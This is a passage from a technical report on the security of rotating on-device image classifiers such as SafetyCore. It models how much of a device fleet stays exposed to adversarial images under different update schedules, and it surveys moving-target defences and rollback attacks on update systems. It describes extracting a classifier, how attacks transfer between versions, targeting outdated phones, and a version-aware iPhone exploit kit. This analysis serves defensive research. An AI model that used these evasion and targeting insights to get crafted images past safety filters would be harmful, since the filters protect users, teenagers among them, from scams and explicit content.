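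These gaps can distort the result in different directions. A device that has been offline for months has probably missed updates, so leaving it out makes the fleet look newer than it is. A phone without Google's services may be old or new. Such phones are irrelevant to SafetyCore because they do not receive it, but they may make up a large part of the fleet for a classifier inside an app that people can install from other stores.

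Apple bases its iOS version figures on iPhones that "transacted" on the App Store on a single day. Pixel Envy's *Apple Updates Its Own iOS Version Figures* notes that the meaning of "transacted" is unclear. If it covers only purchases and downloads, an iPhone whose owner never installs anything new would not be counted. Such owners may well be slower than average to update the system, in which case Apple's figures somewhat overstate the share of iPhones that are up to date.

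Samples from other sources can be much further off. Google's data put Android 16 at 7.5% on 1 December 2025, while TelemetryDeck's *Android Version Market Share in 2025* (2025), which draws on apps that use the company's analytics, put it at 35.47% at the end of November. *Survey says nearly 3 in 5 readers are already on Android 17* (Walker, 2026) reports that 58.2% of voters in a poll on a website for Android enthusiasts had Android 17, a month after Google's figures showed 1%.

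A model vendor can make the same mistake with its own statistics. If a messaging company measures versions only on phones that sent a message this week, it will miss a tablet that a family uses once a month. The vendor would do better to record every device that has run the model and when each one last reported its version. It could then count devices that have stopped reporting separately. Some of them are broken or thrown away, so counting them all as outdated would overstate the problem, while ignoring them would understate it.

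### What fragmentation costs a model maker

A device fleet is fragmented when it mixes system versions, chips and vendors so that no single release fits every device. Phone makers already have to build many variants of each update. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 1,500 variants of a single update for one manufacturer. Acar and colleagues put the figure for Samsung at about 20,000 variants of each security update, counting every combination of phone model, country and carrier.

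A classifier does not need that many, because the model file does not need to differ between carriers, though it may need to differ by memory, chip and the software available to run it. For example, some models may rely on Vulkan, a standard interface through which apps use a phone's graphics processor. In November 2025, Google reported that 7.37% of handheld Android devices had no Vulkan support and that 62.09% supported version 1.1 but nothing newer. A model that required Vulkan 1.3 would have run on about 27% of handhelds. The vendor would need another version for the rest, perhaps one that runs on the main processor.

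The simplest solution is a single model small enough for every supported device, which leaves the vendor only one model to retrain and test. SafetyCore, with its one shared model, seems to work this way. The drawbacks are that a single extraction puts every device at risk and that no phone can use a larger classifier than the weakest phone can run.

Maintaining several models allows better accuracy on newer phones but adds work to each rotation. Suppose a vendor has four variants and replaces all of them monthly. It has to train 48 models a year and check that each one doesn't blur too many harmless photographs or miss too many explicit ones. Because attacks can transfer, the vendor should also test new models against attacks built on old ones. At the twelfth release, a vendor with one model has 11 retired versions to test against. With four variants there are 44 retired models, and testing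 each of the four new ones against all of them takes 176 tests. A vendor could skip the tests between variants, but it would then be assuming that an attack on the small model does not work on the large one.

Back-porting means taking an improvement made for the newest version and adapting it to an older one. For a classifier, this could mean retraining the small model from two years ago on the latest data and saving it in a format that old phones can read. This takes less work than designing a new model for those phones, but someone has to keep the old training code working and hold on to old devices for testing.

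This kind of work is easy to postpone. Shehada and Qian saw eight fixes arrive on Pixel phones, but four came only because Google moved the phone to a different kernel branch and left the old branch unpatched. Google had few Pixel models to support, whereas Samsung had 158 devices on its support list when Acar and colleagues checked. A vendor whose classifier runs on every maker's phones has many more combinations to test.

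The easiest choice is to leave old devices on the last version that fits. They keep a working classifier, which is better for their owners than none, but an attack on that version keeps working for as long as the phones are in use. If the share of devices on Android 13 or older keeps falling at the rate seen between December 2025 and October 2026, it will not halve until about spring 2029.

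## How much of a fleet a rotation schedule protects

The exposed share is the fraction of a fleet running a model version that the attacker can already break. It depends on how often the vendor releases a new model, how soon devices install it, how many devices never do, and how long the attacker takes to break each version. The simple model below, made for this report, combines these four quantities using invented inputs rather than data from a real fleet.

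### A model with four inputs

The inputs are:

- c, the share of devices that never update
- 1/λ, the average number of days between update checks on all other devices, where each check installs the newest model
- T, the number of days between releases
- d, the number of days after a release that the attacker needs to break it, meaning to build a working attack on it

A device is exposed when its model came out more than d days ago. Devices that never update are therefore exposed permanently once their last version passes that age. On any other device, the model's age is X + U, where X is the time since the last check and U is how old the newest model already was at that check. For example, a phone that checked 12 days ago and received a 20-day-old model now runs a 32-day-old one. If d is 30, the phone became exposed two days ago. The exposed share is

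E = c + (1 − c) · P(X + U > d).

If checks happen at random, the chance that a device has gone more than x days without one is e^(−λx). The average of X is then 1/λ rather than half that, because a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long gap between checks than in a short one. U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to T, because devices do not time their checks to match releases.

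When T is at least d, a device may install a model that the attacker has already broken. This happens with probability (T − d)/T. In the remaining cases, U has some value u below d, and the device is exposed if its last check was more than d − u days ago, which has probability e^(−λ(d − u)). Averaging over all values of U gives

P = 1 − [d − (1 − e^(−λd))/λ] / T.

When T is shorter than d, the newest model is never broken yet, and the average becomes

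P = e^(−λd) · (e^(λT) − 1) / (λT).

### Why faster rotation stops helping

Suppose 10% of devices never update and the others check for updates every 14 days on average. The table shows the share of the fleet exposed to an attacker who needs 30 days to break a version and to one who needs seven.

| Time between releases | Exposed share, d = 30 | Exposed share, d = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 82% | 99% |
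| 30 days | 47% | 96% |
| 7 days | 24% | 81% |
| 1 day | 21% | 67% |
| Limit as T approaches zero | 21% | 65% |

With quarterly rotation and d = 30, the newest model is broken for 60 of its 90 days, so even a phone that checked for updates every hour would be exposed two-thirds of the time. Monthly rotation removes this source of exposure, and what remains comes entirely from devices that update late or never. Moving from weekly to daily releases means training and testing seven times as many models but lowers the exposed share by only three percentage points.

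The limit, c + (1 − c)e^(−λd), is the share of devices that never update or have not checked for an update in the past d days. A new release cannot help a device that does not check for it. To lower the limit, a vendor has to make devices check more often, slow the attacker or reduce the share of devices that never update. With weekly rotation and d = 30, halving the average time between checks to seven days would cut the exposed share from 24% to 12%. Doubling the attacker's time to 60 days would have the same effect.

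A vendor that releases slowly, by contrast, gains more from releasing more often than from shortening the time between checks. Under quarterly rotation, halving that time reduces exposure only from 82% to 77%, while switching to monthly releases reduces it to 47%. Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues (2017, *Patch Me If You Can*) similarly found that, for ordinary software on more than 400,000 Windows machines, how promptly users installed patches mattered less than how often new vulnerabilities became public and how quickly vendors delivered fixes.

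Research on moving target defences, which repeatedly change some secret property of a running program, has found that protection also depends on how often the property changes and how the attacker guesses it. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, modelled an attacker who works out a four-byte key one byte at a time and needs at most 1,024 guesses. Changing the key after every 50 or 100 guesses barely helped, because the attacker's chance of success still quickly passed 90%. Changing it after every fourth guess made success far less likely. Against an attacker who tries whole keys at random, even constant changes at most doubled the expected time to succeed.

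In their theoretical model, each change takes effect at once and destroys the attacker's progress. Rotating on-device models does neither, because phones that have not updated still run the model the attacker copied.

### How long an attacker needs

Nobody has published a measurement of d for a rotating on-device model, but the SafetyCore attack suggests it could be short. Guyomard and colleagues recognised the model file by a standard four-character marker near its start. They then used a public tool to convert the model to a format that supports gradient calculations and to recover approximate full-precision weights from the compressed ones. The attack itself took fewer than 30 lines of code. They do not say how long the work took, but much of it was finding the right tools and working out what the model's outputs meant. If the next version used the same file format and outputs, an attacker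 could reuse nearly all of that work.

Planning on every release taking 30 days to break would therefore be risky. If later versions took only one day each to break, even continuous rotation would leave 94% of the example fleet exposed.

However, the model assumes that the attacker breaks every version. An attacker who needed a month for each one, and worked on one at a time, could break only about a quarter of weekly releases. Most phones a few weeks behind would then be running versions that nobody had attacked. Fast rotation is therefore more useful against an attacker with limited time than the table suggests, provided that old attacks do not work on the skipped versions.

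### Attacks that also work on newer versions

So far, a device with an unbroken version has counted as safe. Because attacks can transfer, that is too optimistic. If a fraction τ of attacks also works on versions the attacker has not broken, total exposure becomes

E + (1 − E)τ.

With weekly rotation, d = 30 and τ = 0.3, exposure rises from 24% to 47%, the same as with monthly rotation and no transfer. Releasing a new model every day would only reduce it to 45%.

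Nasr and colleagues provide the most relevant measurement of τ, 35% between two copies of Magika trained with different random seeds. At that value, exposure under weekly rotation would be 50%. They also found that giving the target model a different architecture or changing which parts of a file it reads reduced transfer from a single substitute model, but attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with varied settings could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

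Their most effective defence passes the file's bytes through one round of the AES encryption algorithm, with a secret key, before the model processes them. An attacker with 512 substitute models trained with other keys fooled the defended model only about 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. On a phone, the owner could extract the key together with the model. But a vendor could choose a new key for every release, so the old key would be little use against the next version. Nasr and colleagues did not test this, and their results are for file types, not photographs.

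Transfer can be much lower between models that differ more. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma language models rarely produced harmful output from another. They avoided a refusal much more often, so τ depends on what counts as success. A vendor that retrains a small classifier every week would struggle to make its versions as different as successive generations of a language model.

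τ also depends on the schedule. Weekly rotation gives an attacker 52 models a year to study. Ding and colleagues found that attacks built on seven earlier versions worked on the eighth 75.2% of the time. With τ at that level, weekly rotation would leave 81% of the example fleet exposed, about as much as quarterly rotation would if attacks did not transfer.

### Comparison with published models

The closest published model describes how new Android versions spread. Thomas, Beresford and colleagues (2015), in *The Lifetime of Android API vulnerabilities*, fitted a curve to monthly Google Play statistics going back to December 2009. In their model, no device has the new version for the first 80.7 days after release. The share of devices without that version or a newer one then shrinks by 0.26% a day. Half the devices have it or a newer version 347 days after release, and 95% do after 1,230 days.

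Such a curve shows the limit on rotation. If a vendor released a new model every day and each attack took d days, a device would be safe only if it had a release from the past d days. The exposed share of the fleet would equal the share that still lacked a given release, or anything newer, d days after it came out. On Thomas and colleagues' curve, that share is 100% for d = 30. Half the fleet would be protected only if each attack took 347 days.

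The curve describes old versions of Android, fits individual versions poorly and applies only to models inside the system image. Shehada and Qian provide more recent evidence on system image updates. The Pixel kernel fixes they tracked took a median of 149.5 days, even counted from each vulnerability's public disclosure, when more attackers could learn of it.

Other models leave out the initial wait. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) assumes that patching delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 144 days, so half the systems have a patch after about 100 days. If 1/λ is 144 days in the example, 85% of devices remain exposed under weekly rotation and 83% at the limit. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) also models installation delay as exponential. The exponential distribution is popular partly because it is mathematically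 convenient. It is the only continuous distribution without memory (*Timely Tracking of a Remote Dynamic Source Via Multi-Hop Renewal Updates*, 2023), so the chance of an update tomorrow does not depend on how long a device has already waited.

That work belongs to a field that studies how stale copies of information become. It counts "version age", the number of versions a copy is behind. *Decision Age* (2026) points out that elapsed time grows while the source is idle, but version age does not. For rotation, elapsed time is the better measure. If an attacker needs 30 days, a phone with the newest version can be exposed under quarterly releases, while a phone 20 versions behind can still be safe under daily releases.

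Epidemic models address a different problem, malware that spreads from one machine to the next. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) notes that this research has largely ignored the delay before a patch takes effect. The model here includes that delay. It leaves out spread because a crafted photograph does not copy itself from phone to phone.

*The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, also directly measured something close to the exposed share for ordinary software. The study followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers, mostly between 2008 and 2012. For the 54 vulnerabilities with an exploit that could be dated, a median of 86% of the affected computers were still vulnerable on the day of the first recorded exploit. The true figure may be higher, since some exploits probably existed before anyone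 recorded them.

### Long delays and similar releases

The same study shows that an exponential can badly underestimate how long the last part of an update takes. Chrome's automatic updates reached half the vulnerable computers in 15 days but took 246 days to reach 90% and 447 to reach 95%. An exponential with the same median would have reached those levels in 50 and 65 days.

Including a share of devices, c, that never update corrects some of this error. With c = 10% and 1/λ = 18.5 days, the model matches Chrome's 15-day and 246-day figures, and weekly rotation with d = 30 leaves 32% exposed. That may be too low, because real updating probably slows more gradually between day 15 and day 246. After day 246, the model overstates the share not yet updated, because it counts the last 10% as never updating, although half of those computers eventually did.

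*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also found a long tail in how long vulnerabilities in software releases stay open. Updates can also come in bursts. Nappa and colleagues describe an earlier study of patching for a 2002 vulnerability in OpenSSL, an encryption library. The study fitted an exponential with a half-life of 6.3 days, but administrators patched in two waves, one after the disclosure and another after a worm appeared, with almost no activity a month after each. A half-life calculated during a wave would greatly underestimate the final exposure.

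Assuming that devices check for updates at random times can also overstate the share exposed. If every updating device checked exactly once every 14 days, no model on these devices would be older than 21 days under weekly rotation. With d = 30, only the 10% of the fleet that never updates would be exposed, instead of 24%. Automatic checks are often regular, but devices can miss them.

The share c changes over time as people replace old devices. Carter, Thomas and Beresford checked a forecast in *The lifetime of an Android API vulnerability* (2019) that 95% of Android devices would have a system version with a particular fix by January 2018. The fix reached that level in May 2017 and had reached 98.2% by May 2019. The share without it fell from 5% to 1.8% in those two years, halving about every 16 months. If c fell from 10% to 5% in the example, weekly rotation would leave 19% exposed instead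 of 24%. But c rises again each time a vendor drops support for an old system version.

A release also has to differ enough from the previous one to stop old attacks. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), a defence that switches between several models, gives each one its own training set for the same reason as Ding and colleagues' method. Suppose a vendor releases a model every week but only every fourth one is different enough. T is then effectively 28 days, and the exposed share is 44% instead of 24%. A vendor that counted releases without testing old attacks against them would not notice the difference.

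### The average and the worst-protected devices

In the example, the exposed share is 24% because devices that never update are always exposed, while the rest are exposed about 15% of the time under weekly rotation. The share could also be 24% if every device were exposed about a quarter of the time, or if about a quarter of devices were always exposed and the rest never were.

The differences grow if some of the updating devices are slower than others. In the next table, 60% of the fleet checks every three days on average, 30% checks every 36 days and 10% never updates. The average for the updating devices is still 14 days, and d is still 30.

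| Time between releases | Checks every 3 days | Checks every 36 days | Never updates | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 70% | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| 30 days | 10% | 68% | 100% | 36% |
| 7 days | Under 1% | 48% | 100% | 24% |
| 1 day | Under 1% | 44% | 100% | 23% |

The weekly figure for the whole fleet is the same as before, but almost none of the exposure now falls on the fast group. Moving from quarterly to weekly rotation lowers that group's exposure by 70 percentage points and the slow group's by 41, but leaves the last group's unchanged. Faster rotation therefore lowers average exposure while widening the gap between the best-protected and worst-protected users.

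Real users differ by similar amounts. Nappa and colleagues identified 369 of the computers' users as security analysts from the software they had installed. Half of the analysts' vulnerable copies of Adobe Reader had the patch within 27 days, compared with 188 days for all users. For Firefox, the figures were 13 and 36 days. If the delay in installing a new model were exponentially distributed with the Firefox medians, continuous rotation with d = 30 would leave 20% of the analysts and 56% of all users exposed. A vendor that tested its rotation schedule on its own security staff would therefore greatly overestimate how much of its fleet the schedule protects.

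*Modern Random Access* (2020), which studies how fresh the data from networked devices is, argues for looking beyond the average when stale information could lead to bad decisions. It calculates the probability that information is older than a set limit, which is the same kind of quantity as P(X + U > d). A model vendor could report that probability for each group of devices, such as those running the same system version or located in the same country, and publish the highest figure alongside the average. The average is a fair measure of risk only if attackers choose target devices without regard to the version those devices run.

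## Attackers who choose outdated devices

Suppose a scammer sends one crafted image to each of 1,000 phones picked at random from the example fleet. Under weekly rotation, 24% of the phones are exposed, so about 240 images get past the classifier. If the scammer can tell which phones run a broken version and sends all 1,000 images to those phones, all of them get past the classifier. Both results assume that an attack always works on the version the scammer built it for and never on another.

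A scammer who targets only exposed phones multiplies the success rate by 1/E, where E is the exposed share of the fleet. This factor is only 1.2 under quarterly rotation, which leaves 82% of the fleet exposed, but 4.2 under weekly rotation, which leaves 24% exposed. Selecting targets therefore cancels the benefit of faster rotation until the scammer runs out of exposed phones, and a fleet of 100 million would still contain 24 million of them under weekly rotation.

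Scammers benefit from singling out outdated phones only if their attempts are limited. Otherwise, they could message the whole fleet and reach every exposed phone without knowing which ones were exposed. In practice, attempts are limited because messages cost money and recipients report accounts that send suspicious ones. A failed attempt may still carry less risk against an on-device classifier than against one on a server. SafetyCore does not send Google the content it classifies or the results, so a blocked image does not by itself alert Google.

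Faster rotation can leave some users worse off. In the earlier example with fast, slow and never-updating devices, moving from quarterly to weekly releases cut the share of exposed phones from 79% to 24%. If attackers sent the same number of images under both schedules and aimed them all at exposed phones, each exposed phone would receive 3.3 times as many under the weekly one. Phones that never update are exposed under both schedules, so their owners would be attacked more often without being any better protected.

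### What gives a version away

An attacker who cannot see the model version may be able to guess it from the device model, the app version or the system version. Websites receive some of this information with every request, and Jones and colleagues used it to measure update delays. Someone who sends a text message usually learns much less about the recipient's phone. An app on the phone has access to more information, and on Android it can check which version of Gemini Nano is installed.

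An attacker may need only a rough clue to find outdated phones. If the clue correctly flags 90% of the phones that never update and wrongly flags 10% of the others, 58% of the flagged phones would be exposed under weekly rotation, compared with 24% of the whole fleet.

How much a clue is worth depends on the delivery channel, since the Android version says little about which SafetyCore model a phone has.

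### Owners who decline the update

An owner, such as the teenager in the earlier example, can keep their own phone outdated instead of looking for an outdated device, so the exposed share of the fleet does not matter to them.

Some owners already block SafetyCore entirely. NewReleases' *Anti SafetyCore 1.3.0* describes an add-on that replaces SafetyCore with an empty placeholder app on phones whose owners have taken full control of the system. An optional background mode periodically checks whether Google Play Services has restored the original and, if so, puts the placeholder back. The add-on's stated purpose is to resist Google's quiet installation of the service, not to fool a classifier, but an owner with that much control could also keep an old model.

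Rotation alone does nothing against this attacker. The vendor would also need to stop the phone from using the old model, or have a server refuse phones still running it.

### Evidence from attacks on phone software

Attackers on ordinary software check which version a device is running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone attack kit that contained 23 exploits, programs that each take advantage of a particular flaw. When someone opened a web page carrying the kit, the kit identified the iPhone's model and iOS version, then loaded the matching exploit. Five exploits for the first step of the attack, each written for a different range of versions, together covered iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. The kit did not work on the latest version of iOS.

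A customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the kit in February 2025. That summer, the kit appeared on compromised Ukrainian websites, which served it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group had put it on many fake Chinese finance websites and was attacking iPhones in any location to find cryptocurrency wallets. According to SecurityWeek, the security company iVerify, which analysed the kit independently, called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iOS devices.

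In January 2024, Apple fixed the flaw behind the newest of the kit's five first-step exploits. An iPhone compromised by the kit in December 2025 was therefore almost two years behind on updates, or too old to receive them. The criminals evidently expected to find enough such phones to make the campaign worthwhile.

Android attackers would have plenty of targets too. *The Doom of Device Drivers*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, examined 131 phones and tablets that seven makers released between October 2022 and December 2024. It focused on drivers that any installed app can reach, the programs through which Android controls hardware such as signal processors and AI chips. In the newest firmware the researchers could obtain, 59.1% of the devices had at least one highly critical flaw that was already public when the maker released that firmware. Fixes took up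 to 830 days to arrive.

The flaws also tended to occur together. Of the Xiaomi devices, 49% had three or more of the 21 flaws the researchers checked for. Many Xiaomi phones that started out with a flaw kept it through later updates, and customers got the fix only by buying a newer model. An attacker who finds one known flaw on such a phone can reasonably expect to find others.

Maar and colleagues triggered five of the flaws on a Samsung Galaxy S23 by installing driver versions taken from 13 phones, but they did not carry out a complete attack on a phone. The 59.1% is therefore an estimate of the share of devices that attackers could exploit, not the share they have exploited.

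None of these attacks involved a device's machine-learning models, so the threat that someone will single out phones because they run an old classifier is inferred by analogy. The analogy holds best for a malicious app or an intruder, who can inspect the phone before choosing an attack, as the iPhone kit did. It is weaker for a scammer who sends a picture. The kit could identify each phone because the victim's browser had contacted the attacker's website, but a scammer gets no such information back from sending a picture. Getting one image past a filter is also worth much less than control of a phone that holds cryptocurrency, so fewer attackers would put effort into version checks.

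### Versions that attackers can declare

An attacker can sometimes get outdated behaviour from an up-to-date device. Every Android app declares a target version, the Android release its developers prepared it for. To keep older apps working, Android exempts apps with a low target version from some newer restrictions. A malicious app can deliberately declare a low target version to get these exemptions.

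Google (2019) reported that more than 95% of the spyware it detected outside the Play Store targeted Android 5.1 or older. This let the spyware avoid the prompts that ask users to approve access to things like the microphone, even on phones with a recent Android version.

Google has since closed that route. Android 14 blocks the installation of apps that target versions below Android 6, and Android 15 raised the minimum to Android 7, according to Bayton. Android 16 kept that minimum.

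Christan (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, tested how Google's own apps and Android components protect themselves from other apps on a Pixel 6a with Android 17. One component checked permissions only if the calling app declared a fairly recent target version, so a malicious app could still skip the check by declaring an older one. Christan also recorded seven security-related changes that were not fully in force on the phone. Three were switched off, and four applied only to apps that targeted Android 17. Christan worked alone, tested one phone and chose places where gaps seemed likely, so the results do not show how common such gaps are.

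A model service could repeat the mistake by letting apps request an old model. A vendor might allow this for apps built for the old model, because retraining can shift a classifier's scores. A phone with every update installed would then still run the old model for any app that requested it. Chrome avoids this with Gemini Nano by giving developers no way to stay on an older version.

### What an update reveals

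Attackers can find a flaw in a program by comparing the versions before and after the update that fixes it. The comparison shows which parts changed, and a new safety check often points directly to the flaw. Attackers can then exploit it on every device that has not updated. Devices use a protected number, called a rollback counter, to reject older versions, and an increase in that number can also suggest that those versions have a serious flaw.

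Maar and colleagues made such comparisons between the compiled code of successive driver versions to find out which phones lacked a fix. If a function had not changed, the fix was missing; otherwise, they reconstructed readable code and looked for the new check. Most changes they saw in these drivers were security fixes, which would also make an attacker's search easier.

Comparing the weights of two models reveals much less. Retraining changes almost every weight, and no single change corresponds to a mistake that the vendor corrected. An attacker would learn more by running both models on the same inputs and looking for disagreements. Suppose a vendor retrains a scam filter on messages about fake parcel fees. The new model flags these messages and the old one does not, so the attacker learns that phones with the old filter are a good target for parcel scams.

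Even that discovery mainly saves time, because the attacker could have tried parcel scams on the old model alone. The update also doesn't help an attacker craft adversarial examples against phones that have not installed it, because the old model's weights already supply the gradients. With ordinary software, an attacker may not know a flaw exists until the fix appears. This reasoning is based on how training works, not on an experiment, and it assumes the vendor fully retrained the model. If the vendor changed only the score at which a warning appears, comparing the two versions would show exactly which inputs the old one let through.

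The second model is more useful for attacking phones that have updated. An attacker with both versions can search for a change to an image that fools both, and Ding and colleagues' attacks on seven earlier versions show how well such a change can work on the next version. The attacker can also compare the versions to see when nothing changed, as with the four identical files in Apple's SMS filters.

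Old releases of SafetyCore are easy to find. APKMirror, an online archive of Android apps, offers packages from July 2025 (*Download Android System SafetyCore 1.0.775823542 APK*, 2025) and March 2026 (*What's new in Android System SafetyCore 1.0.881358635*, 2026). But the packages may not contain the classifier, since Guyomard and colleagues found it among files that the service had downloaded separately. An attacker who wanted every version of the model might have to save each one as it came out.

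### The case for a mixed fleet

Despite the risks of old versions, slow updating may do some good by keeping the fleet mixed. If every phone runs the same model, a single attack can work on all of them. If the fleet is spread evenly over five versions and attacks do not transfer between them, an attack on one version reaches only a fifth of the phones.

The iPhone kit gives the argument some support. Its developers needed 23 exploits to cover about four years of iOS releases, and much of that work would have been unnecessary if all iPhones had run one vulnerable version. A version found on only 1% of phones might not be worth attacking.

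Old versions differ from a random sample of possible versions because attackers have had the longest time to study them. Many versions that are rare today were once common enough to be worth attacking, and an attack built then still works on them now. The kit's developers did the work needed to attack many different versions, and at least two other groups later used the kit.

One fleet might run only the newest version while another is spread evenly over the newest and four older ones. An attacker who breaks only the newest version compromises every phone in the first fleet and a fifth of those in the second. An attacker who has broken the four older versions but not yet the newest compromises none of the first fleet and four-fifths of the second. The latter case should be more common, because attackers have had more time with the older versions. Slow updating creates variety that protects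 against every phone being compromised on the same day, but it probably raises the average number exposed.

Devices that look different can also share a weakness. Maar and colleagues found that one test program for a driver flaw could work on phones from several makers because the phones all used the same chip supplier's driver. Similarly, a phone's brand and system version are poor indicators of variety if every phone downloads the same classifier.

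### Defences that vary the model on purpose

A vendor can create variety without relying on old versions. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes that each device train its own models. Its main example is a car that recognises road signs. An attacker can buy the same car, extract the factory model and design stickers that make it misread a sign. If every car retrains its model with its own random numbers, the attacker no longer has the model that the victim's car uses.

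Their system, fMTD, works as follows:

1. The car makes 20 copies of the factory model and adds random noise to the weights of each.
2. It retrains every copy on a stored set of images until the accuracy recovers. On a small computer board, this took about 45 minutes for all 20, and an electric car could do it while charging overnight.
3. When the camera sees a sign, the models vote and the car uses the most common answer. Disagreement between the models is a warning that someone may have tampered with the sign.

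Attacks on the original model fooled a single newly trained model 7% of the time on traffic signs and handwritten digits, and 17% of the time on small photographs. At the best settings, a vote of 20 models correctly classified 98% of the adversarial traffic signs and photographs. The vote was less accurate on digits unless the models were trained from scratch, which took up to four times as much computation.

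These are good results, but the attacks used the smallest changes that would fool the factory model. Song and colleagues found that larger changes transferred more often. An attacker who knows the method could also train their own set of noisy copies and look for a change that fools most of them. The design also assumes that nobody can get into the device, so it offers no protection against owners or intruders.

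Retraining a nudity classifier on each phone would be awkward because the phone would need a collection of explicit training images. Few users would want such a collection, and it would be unacceptable on a teenager's phone. The vendor also could not test each phone's model before it started blurring photographs.

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, moved the training back to a data centre, where a large model trained to resist attacks teaches six small ones, with a penalty for similar gradients among them. The six models run on separate devices, and a controller picks one at random for each image. It sets the probabilities using game theory, assuming that the attacker knows them and responds as well as possible. The defence reduced the success rate of the strongest attack they tested from 71.3% against one fixed model to 58.9%.

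Their results also show how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model's design. In one case, attacks built on a model of the same design as the target succeeded 74% of the time, while those built on four other designs succeeded 43% to 49% of the time. None of the attackers in these tests had the target's weights. Someone who extracted the six models from the devices could look for a change that fooled all of them, and the random choice would then matter much less.

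Morphence, a design for models on servers, is the closest to rotation because it also replaces its models regularly. It makes ten noisy copies of a model, retrains each on differently altered images and trains some of them to resist attacks. It answers each query with the most confident model's prediction, and after 1,000 queries it replaces all ten models with a new set. *Morphence-2.0* adds a detector that sends suspicious inputs to the models trained to resist attacks.

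In its renewal test, the researchers built attacks by querying the first set of models, then tried the successful ones on the next four sets. On handwritten digits, 87% of them stopped working, but on small photographs only 21% did. A photograph filter that rotated its model this way would remain vulnerable to most old attacks. Giving the models different training images helped only a little, lowering the transfer rate on photographs from 84% to 78% for the same kind of attack.

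Later tests were discouraging for the whole approach. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacked several such defences for detecting Android and Windows malware. They trained very different substitute models and tried an altered program on the real detector only after it had fooled enough of the substitutes. This raised evasion by up to 50% over earlier methods, and training the substitutes required querying the detector on no more than 100 programs. They could also tell from a detector's answers that it was switching between models, and in some cases could recover important settings.

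### When variety protects

Whether variety helps depends mostly on how often attacks transfer between versions and whether the attacker knows which version the target runs. The table assumes a fleet spread evenly over five versions and uses three transfer rates from published experiments. In the middle column, the attacker has an attack that works on one version and sends it to random phones. In the last column, the attacker has broken all five versions and knows which one each phone runs.

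| Transfer rate | One attack, versions unknown | All versions broken and known |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (traffic signs, Song and colleagues) | 26% | 100% |
| 35% (file types, Nasr and colleagues) | 48% | 100% |
| 79% (small photographs, *Morphence-2.0*) | 83% | 100% |

One attack would work on every phone in a uniform fleet, so variety helps a lot when transfer is 7% and only a little when it is 79%. Variety gives no protection in the last column. An owner is always in that position with their own phone, because they can look up or extract the version it runs.

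Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. A sender who has broken all five versions can send five images, one made for each version, and needs only one to get through. This works well for a scammer whose victim reads every message, but less well if the first blocked image leads the recipient to block the sender.

Outsiders can often work out which model version a phone runs. Gemini Nano's versions differ between phone models, so anyone who knows that a person has a Pixel 9 can look up its version in Google's public list. A vendor that wanted variety to protect users from senders would do better to train several current versions and assign them to phones at random, so that neither the phone's model nor its age revealed the version. This would multiply the work of testing each release.

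## How software updates prevent rollback, and how well it works

After a phone installs an update, someone can still put the old version back. Makers of ordinary software have known about this problem for years, and most phones now have several defences against it. The defences stop different attackers, and some depend on phone makers raising a number, which they often forget or choose not to do.

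### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

Suppose version 6 of a program has a known flaw and version 7 fixes it. In a rollback attack, an attacker makes a phone that has version 7 accept version 6. In a freeze attack, an attacker hides version 7 from a phone that still has version 6, for example by answering every update check with last month's reply. A rule against installing older versions does not stop a freeze attack, because the phone stays on version 6.

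The Update Framework's *Security*, which lists known attacks on update systems, also describes mix-and-match attacks. These combine files the vendor never published together, such as the new program with an old library it depends on. Each file is genuine, but the combination may contain a flaw that version 7 was meant to remove.

Vendors sometimes return to an old version on purpose because the new one is faulty, as AICore can with its models. The phone may end up with the same file as after a rollback attack, and the only difference is who made the decision. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft internet standard, reflects this distinction by requiring a number that rises with each update, to stop malicious actors from reverting firmware "against the policies of the relevant authority". A device that refuses every lower number also blocks rollbacks the vendor intends.

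A phone that has spent two months in a drawer also runs version 6, but nobody has attacked it. Rollback protection doesn't help because the phone never installed a newer version. The vendor may be unable to tell it from a frozen phone, since neither installs version 7.

### Why a signature is not enough

A vendor signs each release with a private key, and devices check the signature with the matching public key. The check confirms that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. Version 6 still passes this check after the vendor publishes version 7, because the new release changes neither the old file nor its signature. *Not To Be Trusted*, a write-up of a December 2025 talk on phone security, describes this as the difference between authenticity and freshness.

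Knockel, Ristenpart and Crandall (2018), in *When Textbook RSA is Used*, studied the updates of QQ Browser, a Chinese browser with hundreds of millions of users. They used three attacks by someone who controls the victim's network connection to show that an update process can be insecure even if it checks signatures on downloads. On Android, that attacker could not replace the browser with an older version, because Android itself refuses to downgrade an app.

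Vendors could sign each release with a new key and have devices stop trusting the old one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, call this the obvious solution but consider it hard to introduce, especially on old devices, where the keys belong to a chain of trust that starts in the hardware. Vendors usually keep the same key, number the releases and have each device store the highest number it has accepted.

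### Version numbers and expiry dates in The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for secure software updating. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular package managers, the programs that install software on Linux. A device that uses TUF downloads several small signed files before it downloads any software:

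- The root file lists the keys that the device should trust for the other files.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot file. An automatic process signs a new one at regular intervals.
- The snapshot file lists the current version numbers of the targets files.
- A targets file lists the software available for download, with the size and hash of each item. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents.

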